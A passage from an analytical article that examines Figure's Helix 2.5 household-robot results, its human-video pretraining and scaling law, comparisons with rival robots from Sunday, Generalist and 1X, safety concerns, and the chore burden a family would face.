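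Two other projects support Figure more directly. NVIDIA's EgoScale (2026) used more than 20,000 hours of human video together with the recorded paths of people's hands. Yuan and colleagues report that its robots handled objects better as the amount of video grew. They also report that in the second project, HumanScale, pretraining on carefully selected human demonstrations could beat pretraining on an equal amount of robot data. This is the comparison in the second row of the table of missing tests, but it was made on a different system, and Index consists of whatever its contributors choose to film, minus what Figure filters out.

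### How the results could fit together

The conflict with Physical Intelligence is probably less serious than it looks, because the two companies trained in opposite orders and so used video for different purposes. A model can learn one missing fact from 14 hours of video at the end of training only if it already recognises that a person's hand and a robot's gripper are doing the same thing, and it seems to learn this only from varied experience. Figure used video at the start to provide that experience.

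The amounts of video also differ greatly. At its August rate, Index took in as much video as the entire human collection in *EgoStudy* roughly every 62 minutes, before filtering. Physical Intelligence's researchers wrote that learning from vast collections of people's everyday activity during pretraining still needed more work. Figure attempted this, and a result from 14 hours of video can't show that it failed. Figure 03's hands may also have helped, since they have five fingers each, while Physical Intelligence's robots have simple grippers.

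Scale and shape can't fully explain why Figure's gain is so much larger than the one in *EgoStudy*. The more obvious reason is that the models in *EgoStudy* could already interpret images and had hundreds of hours of robot data before the researchers added more video, whereas Figure's policy without Index had only the task data. Much of the 48-point gain therefore probably came from basic knowledge that a vision-language model could also have supplied. The Helix 02 comparison suggests that Index added something more, but nobody outside Figure can say whether it added five points or thirty.

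A test modelled on the eggs would be more convincing than a larger version of the same comparison. All three chores were in Figure's task data, so the robot never had to do anything it could have learned only from people. Figure could choose something common in Index but absent from the task data, such as folding towels in thirds instead of in half, and ask the robot to do it.

The way Helix 2.5 recovers from mistakes, which Figure credits largely to pretraining, may help show whether video of people produced the gain. If the task data contained no examples of a robot stepping back from a bed and trying again from the other side, and the policy without Index never did so, the robot almost certainly learned this from people. To check, Figure would only need to search the task data and count recoveries in recordings it already has.

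## Whether more data can make the robot dependable

Figure treats the remaining failures largely as a problem of scale. 极客公园 describes the hope that with more data, a bigger model and more computing power, the 56% would keep rising, as the abilities of early language models did. It is easier to judge how far it has to rise by looking at individual objects, such as a toy or a towel.

### How few mistakes a tidy room allows

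A robot that fails on one toy in sixteen leaves most living rooms unfinished. Figure's 40% corresponds to about 94% per toy, if each of 14 toys has the same chance of reaching the basket and failures are independent. To finish the room 95% of the time, the robot would need

success rate per toy = 0.95^(1/14) ≈ 99.6%

The same calculation works for the other chores:

| Chore | Success per item now | Needed for 95% on the whole chore | Cut in failures per item |
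|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room (14 toys) | 94% | 99.6% | 17-fold |
| Folding towels (4 towels) | 89% | 98.7% | 9-fold |
| Making the bed (2 pillows, 2 duvet corners) | 91% | 98.7% | 7-fold |

The bed row leaves out the requirement to spread the duvet flat, so it is the roughest of the three.

To go from 94% to 99.6% success per toy, the robot would have to cut its mistakes from one in 16 toys to one in about 270. Halving the failures per toy would raise the share of tidy rooms from 40% to 64%, and further halvings would raise it to 80%, 89% and 95%. Because the early gains are the largest, a fast rise from 56% over the next year or two would not mean that the robot was about to become dependable.

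All this assumes that failures are independent, which is only roughly true. Suppose one toy lands behind a sofa, where the robot can't reach it, in half of the trials, and the robot finishes 80% of the others. The average success rate is again 40%, but even perfect grasping would raise it only to 50%. To do better, the robot would need to learn to reach behind sofas, which more videos of people picking toys off open carpet wouldn't teach it.

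Retries complicate the arithmetic too, because the 94% already includes them. If the robot gets three independent tries at each toy, a single grasp only has to work 60% of the time:

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

With six tries, the success rate reaches the 99.6% needed for a tidy room, and a minute per toy may be enough time for that many. But a grasp that failed because the toy is wedged under a chair will fail again unless the robot changes something. The change of angle in Figure's video is therefore important, even though it retrieved only one toy.

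### ACT-2: 778 folds out of 785

In July 2026 Sunday, Tony Zhao's company, reported that its ACT-2 model had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. An attempt was one garment, while Figure counted sets of four towels, so 极客公园 warns against comparing the two rates directly. Converting the units is easy if the folds are independent:

0.991⁴ ≈ 96%

So the difference in units explains only a small part of the gap between 62% and 99%.

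Time may explain more. Sunday's robot took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per successful fold, and the slowest tenth took more than 3 minutes 14 seconds. Figure allowed three minutes per towel. If that limit had applied to each of Sunday's garments separately, at least a tenth of the successful folds would have been too slow, and a set of four would have succeeded at most

(0.9 × 0.991)⁴ ≈ 63%

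of the time, which is almost exactly Figure's rate. If the robot could share 12 minutes among four garments, most sets would pass. Shirts and trousers also need more folds than towels, so the calculation doesn't show that the two robots are equally good. It does show how much a success rate depends on the rules.

Sunday tested ACT-2 in homes that were new to the model, and used no data from those homes or their garments to fine-tune it for folding or to choose a checkpoint. The robot, Memo, took clothes from piles on beds and from baskets, including some on the floor, and folded them from either side or the foot of the bed. But Sunday doesn't say how many homes it used, and 785 attempts in five homes would be much weaker evidence than 785 in fifty. The job is also narrower than Figure's, because Memo has wheels and Sunday left out socks and underwear.

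Sunday was more open about its scoring. The company set its rules beforehand, one annotator graded each attempt, and a second reviewed the grade. It has also posted video of every attempt, so outsiders can check the seven failures and look for others.

ACT-2 is good evidence that robots that learn from people can do better than 56%. Like Helix 2.5, it was first trained on recordings of human behaviour, though Sunday's contributors wore sensors. But the company says that pretraining alone didn't make the model reliable enough, and that it kept training the model on difficult cases and on failures from repeated use.

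### Figure's scaling law

Figure's main evidence for its bet on data is a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of data and a model's prediction loss. The company trained four models of equal size on subsets of Index. Each subset was twice as large as the previous one and contained all of it. Figure then fine-tuned the models on the same task data. It measured their loss on recordings they had not trained on, according to 智东西.

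The loss fell with each doubling of the data. Before training the largest model, Figure predicted its loss from those of the three smaller ones. 腾讯科技 reports that the prediction missed by 0.54% of the total fall in loss between the smallest dataset and the largest. Figure calls this the first scaling law for human-to-robot transfer measured on a humanoid.

Scaling laws usually take the form of a power law. The robotics company Generalist published one for its own models in November 2025, and Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* writes it as

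L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the loss, D is the amount of pretraining data, and engineers choose the constants D_c and α to fit their measurements. Each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by 2^(−α). The accounts of Helix 2.5 don't give Figure's constants, so the following numbers are invented, with α = 0.1 and a starting loss of 0.1000:

| Amount of data | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1× | 0.1000 |
| 2× | 0.0933 |
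| 4× | 0.0871 |
| 8× | 0.0812 |

Each doubling of the data removes about 7% of the remaining loss. The loss falls by 0.0188 in total, and an error of 0.54% of that is about 0.0001, so Figure's prediction would have been off by one in the last decimal place.

That forecast is accurate, but it tests the law only once. Engineers often add a constant to the formula for the error that no amount of data can remove. With that constant, the curve has three adjustable numbers and can pass exactly through any three points that fall at a slowing rate, so a good fit to the first three models isn't evidence for the law. Only the fourth model could have contradicted it, and that model was just one doubling beyond the third.

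Figure wants to expand Index a hundredfold. In the invented example, a curve with a floor at 0.02 can stay within about 0.0001 of the losses in the table. At 100 times the smallest dataset, the two curves would still differ by only about 0.001, so uncertainty about the exact curve is a fairly small problem. A bigger problem is that the trend may change outside the range Figure measured.

Model size is the most likely cause of such a change. When Generalist trained models of different sizes on increasing amounts of data, the one with a billion weights soon stopped improving, while those with six and seven billion kept improving. Figure held model size fixed, so a test with an eightfold increase in data could miss the point at which its network stops improving.

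The best-known law for human video can't continue indefinitely either. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and found that the loss followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

almost perfectly. D has to be in thousands of hours, although the paper says hours, because the loss would otherwise be negative. The formula reaches zero when ln(D) = 8, at about 3 million hours. No model can predict people's movements perfectly, so the line has to flatten before that. At the upload rate of August 2026, Index receives 3 million hours in about ten weeks. Figure's models and loss are different, but the company is moving into a range that the NVIDIA experiment never reached. Zheng and colleagues decline to extrapolate beyond their data. *λ0* (2026), which measured the loss of a humanoid's model over a twentyfold range of human data, likewise calls its fitted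 lines descriptive.

More video may also help little without suitable data to connect it to the robot. In *EgoVerse* (2026), eight hours of varied human recordings brought no significant gain on their own, but they helped once training also included human recordings closely matched to the robot's task. Figure could therefore have to improve its task data along with Index.

### From a lower loss to a finished chore

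A low prediction loss doesn't guarantee a folded towel, since one bad pinch can spoil the fold. The loss also increases when the policy pulls a towel from the left and the person in the recording pulled from the right, though either would work.

Still, several experiments have found that more human data improves real behaviour as well as the loss. In *EgoScale*, the average score on five jobs, including sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of data to 0.71 with 20,000. Zheng and colleagues gave partial credit, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean 71% of attempts succeeded. For example, a robot earned 0.5 for picking up a single card, even if it never put the card in the holder.

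*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) counted only completed tasks as successes and still found that results improved with every increase in human data, up to 7,831 hours. The robot data, the model and the number of training steps stayed the same. This is closer to what Figure needs to show, although with only 20 trials on each of four tasks, chance could have had a large effect on the results.

Sunday's data show that the same loss can go with quite different success rates. The company compared models trained on carefully selected data with models trained on a uniform sample:

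| Pretraining data | Validation loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the full amount, selected for quality | 0.0682 | 88% |
| 50% of the full amount, uniform sample | 0.0682 | 64% |

A buyer would care a great deal about those 24 points, but the loss does not reflect them. Within each kind of data, though, a lower loss went with more successful folds. Sunday therefore uses the loss to choose data before it runs expensive robot trials, which is sensible as long as it still runs the trials.

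Generalist also supplements prediction error with reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is low when the movements a policy proposes all lie close to ones that people made. Models that did well on both measures tended to perform better after fine-tuning.

Everything in Figure's forecast depends on how steeply failures fall as the loss falls. If failures per toy shrank in proportion to the loss, with the invented α of 0.1, then a 17-fold cut would require

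17^(1/0.1) = 17¹⁰ ≈ 2 trillion

times as much data. That would make Figure's plan hopeless. But failures can fall much faster than the loss. In Sunday's models trained on selected data, eight times as much pretraining data went with a 7% lower loss and a 27-fold cut in failures, from 24.4% to 0.9%. If Figure's robot improved like that, one more eightfold expansion of Index would be enough.

The optimistic case relies heavily on Sunday's best model. Most of the improvement came in the single doubling that led to that model, and other work may have contributed. Neither number is a forecast for Helix 2.5. The range between them runs from a dependable robot in 2027 to none at all, and Figure's loss curve can't narrow it.

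Figure could reduce the uncertainty about whether more data would make the robot dependable by testing all four of its scaling models in unfamiliar homes. The published robot trials compare only a policy without Index and one with it. Success rates for all four models would show whether each doubling of the data still removes a useful share of the failures or whether most of the benefit came from the first few thousand hours.

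### The $3.5 billion commitment

Without waiting for that answer, Figure announced a deal with Nscale, a London company that rents out computing power for AI, on 3 September 2026, two weeks before it presented Helix 2.5. Figure said that its initial commitment was $3.5 billion and that it intended to go beyond $6 billion, and described itself as "largely bound by data and compute". The deal covers up to 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. By comparison, Zheng and colleagues pretrained their largest model on 256 processors of an earlier generation.

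The scaling law supports only part of this spending. As 腾讯科技 notes, Figure varied the amount of data but kept model size fixed, so it has not shown that a larger Helix would perform better. Generalist's results suggest that a larger model would at least have the capacity to learn from more video. But the $3.5 billion is more than 230 times what Figure had paid Index's contributors by late August, and most of it goes toward model size, which Figure's experiment did not test.

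Figure's $3.5 billion commitment to Nscale shows confidence, but it isn't independent evidence that the method works. Dina (2026) points out in *Nscale Figure deal* that Nscale is buying a stake in Figure, its own customer, and that Nvidia has invested in both companies. Some people on Wall Street worry that such circular deals make demand look larger than it is. Figure had raised only $1.9 billion, according to the headline of Koetsier's *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale* (2026). It will probably need new investors or substantial revenue to meet the commitment.

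The deal will not help soon, either. According to Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale commits compute worth $3.5 billion* (2026), Nscale aims to install the first processors in Texas in the second half of 2027. Any improvement in Helix before then has to come from Figure's existing computers, better data or better training methods.

### How Generalist went from 64% to 99%

Generalist's next model suggests that training methods can matter as much as data. In April 2026 the company presented GEN-1, which it pretrained on recordings from devices that people wear while they work, without any robot data. For each new job, it then used about one hour of robot data. Generalist compared three versions on the same jobs:

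| Job | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns look much like Figure's comparison with and without Index. Pretraining took the robots from nearly useless to succeeding more often than not. Figure still has to get from 64% to 99%.

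Generalist's dataset roughly doubled in that step, from 270,000 hours to over half a million, while the failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. But the company also used more computing power, improved the pretraining, added human guidance, and let the robots learn from their own experience. It hasn't published how much each change contributed. GEN-0's highest success rates had required more than 550 hours of data for the specific jobs.

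These were also repetitive jobs, such as folding T-shirts 86 times in a row, and Generalist didn't test them across dozens of unfamiliar homes. The company says not every job it tried reached 99%. Its later work helps robots adapt faster, but that doesn't make them dependable. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, robots learned short tasks from five minutes of data each and succeeded 83% of the time on average. At that rate, a robot would complete a chore with four such steps less than half the time.

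### Learning from the robot's own failures

A policy trained by imitation learns what people did, but not which of its own habits lead to failure. If Helix 2.5 tends to drag towels off the edge of a table, videos of people who never do this may not correct it. Reinforcement learning can, because the robot practises and training favours the movements that led to better results.

A common version uses a second network, which learns from past attempts to estimate the robot's chance of finishing from any given situation. Training then scores each movement by its advantage:

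advantage = chance of success after the movement − chance of success before it

Suppose the robot has a 70% chance of finishing the towels, and one bad pull lowers it to 40%. The advantage of that pull is −0.3, and training makes the policy less likely to repeat it. A retry that corrects the mistake has a positive advantage. The policy can therefore learn even from a failed attempt, including from the good movements before the mistake.

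Physical Intelligence used this idea in its π*0.6 model, presented in November 2025. The robots learned from demonstrations, their own attempts, and corrections by people who took over when something went wrong. On the hardest jobs, this more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The company's newer models also receive information about each recorded episode during training, which helps a single model learn from a wider mix of data.

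Halving failures is a big improvement for one round of practice, but Figure's robot would need about four such halvings of its failure rate per toy to tidy 95% of living rooms. Later rounds may be harder, because the remaining failures are rarer and more varied. Once the robot succeeds with 99% of toys, it has to handle a hundred on average to make one new mistake it can learn from.

Practice also requires someone to scatter the toys again and decide whether each attempt succeeded, and a heavy robot can break things while it learns. But Figure has the machines for it. It says it has built more than 350 Figure 03 robots, according to 极客公园. If each attempted ten chores a day at the success rate in the thirty homes, the fleet would produce about 1,500 failures a day, eight times as many as occurred in the whole test.

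It would be no use if the robot learned only to cope with Figure's own practice rooms. Sunday has tested this risk by giving models with different amounts of pretraining the same further training, then comparing them in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings:

| Share of pretraining data | Success in familiar places | Success in new places |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
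| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model without pretraining had learned to fold, but could hardly do it in new places. With an eighth of the data, most of the skill carried over. Sunday ran only 50 trials for each rate, so even the 100% in the last row is compatible with a true failure rate of several percent. The pattern is still clear, and it suggests a different role for Index from the one Figure forecasts. Broad human data may allow a robot to practice a skill in a few places and then use it everywhere, even if the data never makes the robot dependable by itself.

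This division of labour may suit Helix 2.5, which already did about as well in new homes as Helix 02 did in a familiar place. If many of its remaining failures come from clumsiness that would show up anywhere, practice addresses them more directly than video of another hundred thousand kitchens would.

For the three chores, Figure has described only pretraining and fine-tuning, not practice of this kind. The 183 failures from the test would be an obvious place to start, since they show where the robot goes wrong. But once Figure trains on them, the thirty homes will no longer be unfamiliar, and the company will have to rent others to test whether the robot has improved.

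## How far the robot is from ordinary households

Households can't buy or lease a Figure 03 yet. Adcock says consumer sales will begin only once Figure has proved that the robot is safe and reliable, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A household robot would have to do many other jobs, work unsupervised for hours and be safe around a toddler. The thirty-home test measured none of these abilities.

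### Figure's plans in December 2026

At a company meeting in early November, Adcock told employees that Figure might have created the first flicker of general intelligence for robots, which he calls "baby AGI". Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that the claim concerns a new model trained on Index. By then, 210,000 people a week were sending Figure video, and the company was receiving 81 minutes of it every second, up from 30 in August. A count of the new model's successes and failures in unfamiliar homes would make the claim much easier to judge.

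Figure has also finished designing its next robot, Figure 04. Adcock compares it to the first iPhone but has given no date for showing it. The company had more than $2 billion in cash, which is more than the $1.9 billion it had reportedly raised by the time of the Nscale deal, so some of the money must be new.

In a podcast published on 16 November, Adcock hoped that a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home "in the next sub six months, perhaps even sooner", which means by about May 2027. He stressed that he could not promise it. Suppose that two hours of work consist of 12 chores of ten minutes each. At the average success rate in the thirty homes, the chance of finishing all of them would be

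0.56¹² ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. To have an even chance, the robot would need to succeed at about 94% of chores. Figure would therefore have to cut its failure rate from 44% to 6% in half a year, on a wider range of jobs. The target is easier if "do" means only that the robot keeps working and gets most things right.

Adcock expects Figure to lease its home robots. In 2025 he forecast a price of $20,000 to $30,000 at high production volumes, according to *The Future is Humanoid* (2025). Spread over five years, that comes to $333 to $500 a month before interest, repairs and support.

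### Earlier forecasts and what happened

Figure has made confident forecasts about the home before:

| Forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early 2025: testing in homes to begin in late 2025, with Figure 02 | Figure published its first counted trials in unfamiliar homes in September 2026, with Figure 03 |
| 2025: useful work in homes is "single-digit years away" | Still open |
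| October 2025: 100,000 robots in four years | About 1,000 by late July 2026 |
| November 2026: hours of chores in any home within six months | Due by about May 2027 |

The home-testing forecast appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Figure sets humanoid robot home trials after shunning OpenAI brain* (2025). Figure may have run private tests on that schedule, but the results it later published came from rented homes, and a trial with a family in its own home would have been more demanding. In fairness to Adcock, The Decoder reported that the 2025 plan had moved home testing forward by two years, so a test in September 2026 was still ahead of the original schedule.

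OODA Loop's *Figure AI founder Brett Adcock says there will soon be as many* reports the "single-digit years" forecast, which can't be proven wrong until 2034. The prediction for May 2027 is much more useful because outsiders can soon check it.

### A thousand robots, mostly at work for Figure

Figure can now build humanoids much faster than it can place them in homes. By late April 2026 it had built about 350 Figure 03 robots, and on 23 July Adcock announced the thousandth, according to AlgeriaTech. That is about 650 in three months, or seven a day. Figure reports that its factory had demonstrated a rate of one robot an hour, which is consistent with seven a day if the line ran for roughly one shift a day.

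At seven a day, the factory would build about 2,600 robots a year. Figure wants 100,000 within four years, which would take an average of 25,000 a year, and Adcock now says the factory could build about 40,000 a year at full rate. Figure 03's components cost 90% less than its predecessor's, according to Koetsier's *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month*, but that saving leaves out assembly, support and the cost of training Helix.

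Most of these robots have not gone to customers. Figure uses them for research, data collection, work on household chores and developing commercial uses. In November Adcock counted "well over a thousand" on a campus with 700 to 800 staff. The production numbers show that manufacturing probably won't delay a home robot, but they are weak evidence of demand.

However, Figure is preparing to maintain robots in people's homes. It has set up a system for tracking repairs at customer sites and homes, procedures for recalls, and a way to send new software to the whole fleet at once.

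### What a household needs beyond three chores

Figure chose the chores in the thirty homes, but an owner would expect to choose them. The company's videos of other jobs don't show what happens when someone asks for a chore it hasn't prepared. Letting the residents of each home write the list would be a simple way to test this.

To work unsupervised for hours, a robot must also keep running. Figure's first robot ran for about an hour before a fault and its second for about a day, according to Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*. With Figure 03, the company sees faults weekly. It is unclear whether each robot has a fault once a week or the whole fleet does, though Adcock's remark that the total rises as the fleet grows suggests something closer to a weekly fault per robot. These faults are breakdowns, so a robot that runs all week without one may still fail to finish its chores.

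Breakages are harder to assess because toys, towels and bedding usually survive a fall. The completion rules included no separate penalty for damaging a lamp or scratching a table, and the published totals don't count such accidents. A household would want to know how many glasses the robot breaks per thousand it handles. Better hands should help, but Vargas (2026) argues in *Home robots can already walk* that a rival robot with good hardware, including touch sensors and force control, still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

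There is more evidence that the robot can handle stairs. Until spring 2026, System 0, the network that keeps the robot balanced, could not use the cameras. The robot walked well on flat floors, but stairs required special settings and help from an operator. Figure then gave System 0 a three-dimensional picture of the ground ahead, built from head-camera images, and trained it in simulation on thousands of randomly varied terrains. Figure reports that the same weights worked on real stairs without further training. The company has not published how often the robot stumbles, and a fall on a staircase is about the worst failure a household robot could have. Climbing is also harder with a laundry basket that hides the next step than with free hands.

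Children and pets may be the largest gap. The results include no measurements of the robot working around them. A dog may run between the robot's feet, or a toddler may grab the duvet while the robot is pulling it. Figure could begin testing with dummies and remote-controlled toys, which would at least show whether the robot notices small, low objects that move unpredictably.

Then there is privacy. A household robot carries cameras into bedrooms, and Figure 03's wireless link can send 10 gigabits a second so that the fleet can upload terabytes for training, according to Figure. At full speed, a terabyte would take

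8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes

Uploading data from the robot is useful for improving Helix, but a family would need to know what data leaves the house, who views it and whether the robot still works if they refuse. Figure's announcement of the robot describes the upload system but doesn't cover these points.

### The safety lawsuit

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives, including Adcock, that its robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed him for "poor performance" and would discredit the allegations in court. As of 6 December 2026, no court had tested any of the claims at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

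The allegation about strength is plausible, since a robot that can carry 20 kg needs strong motors. Many useful machines could injure someone badly, so the important questions for a household are whether the robot reliably limits its force near people and whether anyone responsible for safety at Figure can delay a launch. The lawsuit is more relevant to the second question.

A verdict may not settle whether the current robot is safe. A win for Gruendel would not prove it dangerous, because his warnings may concern earlier machines or software, and Figure could show that it had good reason to dismiss him without showing that the robot is safe. A trial could make internal test results public, which would help outsiders more than the verdict, but a settlement might keep them private.

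### Why a walking robot is hard to make safe

Engineers often protect people from an industrial robot by stopping it when somebody comes too close. An arm bolted to the floor stays where it is when its power goes off, but a humanoid without power falls over. Figure 03 weighs 61 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, an assumed but reasonable distance for a robot of its height, the fall releases

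61 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.7 m ≈ 420 joules

That is about the energy a 20 kg weight gains by falling just over two metres. Only part of it would go into a person underneath, and foam would soften the impact, but it could still seriously injure a small child.

A humanoid needs a way to stop that keeps it upright or lowers it gently. Figure has written software, which it calls fallback ladders, that lets the robot reduce its performance or recover safely after a non-critical fault. Critical faults, such as a sudden loss of power or a broken leg joint, are harder to handle.

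Safety standards lag behind household humanoids. ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, first appeared in 2014, long before companies took orders for these machines. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively. It covers industrial workplaces, where employers can train staff and mark off areas, so it would not directly settle what is safe in a living room with a crawling baby.

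Figure has published more about battery safety. Its battery has protection at several levels, from the single cell to the whole pack, and is certified under UN 38.3, a standard for transporting lithium batteries safely. The certification is worth having, but it doesn't cover the risk of the robot hurting someone as it moves, such as by stepping on their foot.

Experience from factories is only limited evidence of how safe the robot would be in a home. BMW Group concluded from its pilot with Figure that humanoids can safely perform precise, repeatable steps under real production conditions. But BMW had also installed extra safety barriers and partitions, as Salvador notes. The pilot is good evidence that a robot can work safely when the factory keeps people away from it, but in a home someone may be standing at the same table while the robot folds towels.

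### What rivals are selling

Humanoid makers shipped more than 38,000 robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to a count by Counterpoint Research in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. The home is still mainly a market of pre-orders and promises:

| Robot | Price for households | Timing | Part played by people |
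|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | Not announced; lease likely | After Figure has proved safety and reliability | None in the counted trials, except for safety stops that ended a trial |
| 1X's NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | US deliveries planned from 2026 | Remote operators for chores it can't do |
| Sunday's Memo | Not announced | Beta test planned for late 2026 | Households supply training data |
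| Tesla's Optimus | Not announced | Shipping planned for 2027 | Not known for a home product |

NEO is the furthest along as a product. The Californian company 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025 and asks for a refundable deposit of $200. According to 1X and Salvador, buyers who pay $20,000 get priority delivery in 2026, subscriptions start later, and other countries follow from 2027. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, adds that subscribers must commit to six months and that the robot runs for four hours on a charge. After about 40 months, a subscriber will have paid as much as a buyer.

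How much NEO can do on its own is less certain. DroneXL (2025) reports that when the Wall Street Journal tested NEO before the launch, every task needed a remote operator watching through the robot's cameras. According to The Robot Report, 1X promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. For other chores, owners can book an operator, who does the job while the robot collects data to learn from. Notebookcheck notes that 1X has not specified which functions will be fully autonomous at launch.

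In October 2026, a year after that first test, Salvador treated the deliveries as company plans, not as evidence that many households had NEO. On 25 October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра described the robot as already on sale but still controlled by a person in a virtual-reality headset. Someone who buys NEO now is therefore paying partly for remote labour and partly for the chance that software updates will replace it.

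Starting with remote operators may be sensible, because they can handle chores that no policy has learned and each session produces the kind of robot data that video from Index lacks. Remote operation also lets a stranger see into the home. 1X offers no-go areas and can blur people's faces, but an operator folding underwear or sorting post will still learn a lot about the family.

Sunday has taken a slower route. Its contributors have used sensor gloves to record chores in more than 500 households ahead of a beta test planned for late 2026, according to Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*. Sunday's robot, Memo, folds clothes with a 99% success rate, which makes it look more dependable than Helix 2.5, although on a narrower job. Its wheels also remove much of the danger of falling, but they keep it on one floor. The beta test will have to show whether families can live with it.

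Optimus is the hardest to assess. Tesla is converting a former car plant in Fremont, California, to build it, and HumanoidMegaHub reports that shipping will begin in 2027, but the first robots may not go to homes.

Of these companies, only Sunday, with its folding test, has published anything as informative about whole chores in unfamiliar homes as Figure's 420 trials. NEO may reach more families first, but Figure has been more open about how its robot performs without an operator.

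### A week of chores

Suppose a family leases a robot that performs exactly as Helix 2.5 did. It asks the robot to tidy the living room and make one bed every day, and to fold four towels three times a week. Someone steps in whenever the robot doesn't finish:

| Chore | Times a week | Success rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | 7 | 40% | 4.2 |
| Making the bed | 7 | 67% | 2.3 |
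| Folding four towels | 3 | 62% | 1.1 |
| Total | 17 | | 7.6 |

The family would have to help the robot seven or eight times a week. If the results are independent, it would avoid helping on only 27% of days with no towels to fold, and 17% of days with towels. It would have to help on five or six days out of seven, and would go a whole week without helping about once in 41,000 weeks.

Many of these interventions would be small, since a failed living room may have only one or two toys left on the floor, but somebody has to check every chore. Suppose checking takes half a minute, putting a failure right takes two minutes, and doing the chore by hand takes two and a half. The family then spends

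17 × 0.5 + 7.6 × 2 ≈ 24 minutes

a week on the robot's work, compared with about 42 minutes without a robot. It saves 18 minutes. Those times are invented, but under any similar ones the three chores alone would hardly justify several hundred dollars a month, even if the robot never failed.

Figure's totals are consistent with uneven results. The robot could have succeeded 12 times out of 14 in half of the homes and 4 times out of 14 in the other half. If so, a family in the first group would have to step in two or three times a week, and a family in the second about 12 times. A remote operator could take over some of this work, but the robot would need just as much help.

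If the robot succeeded at each chore 95% of the time, the family would have to step in a little less than once a week. At 99%, they would step in about once every six weeks and could probably stop checking its work. At that rate, if each Figure 03 still had a fault every week, breakdowns would interrupt the family more often than unfinished chores would.
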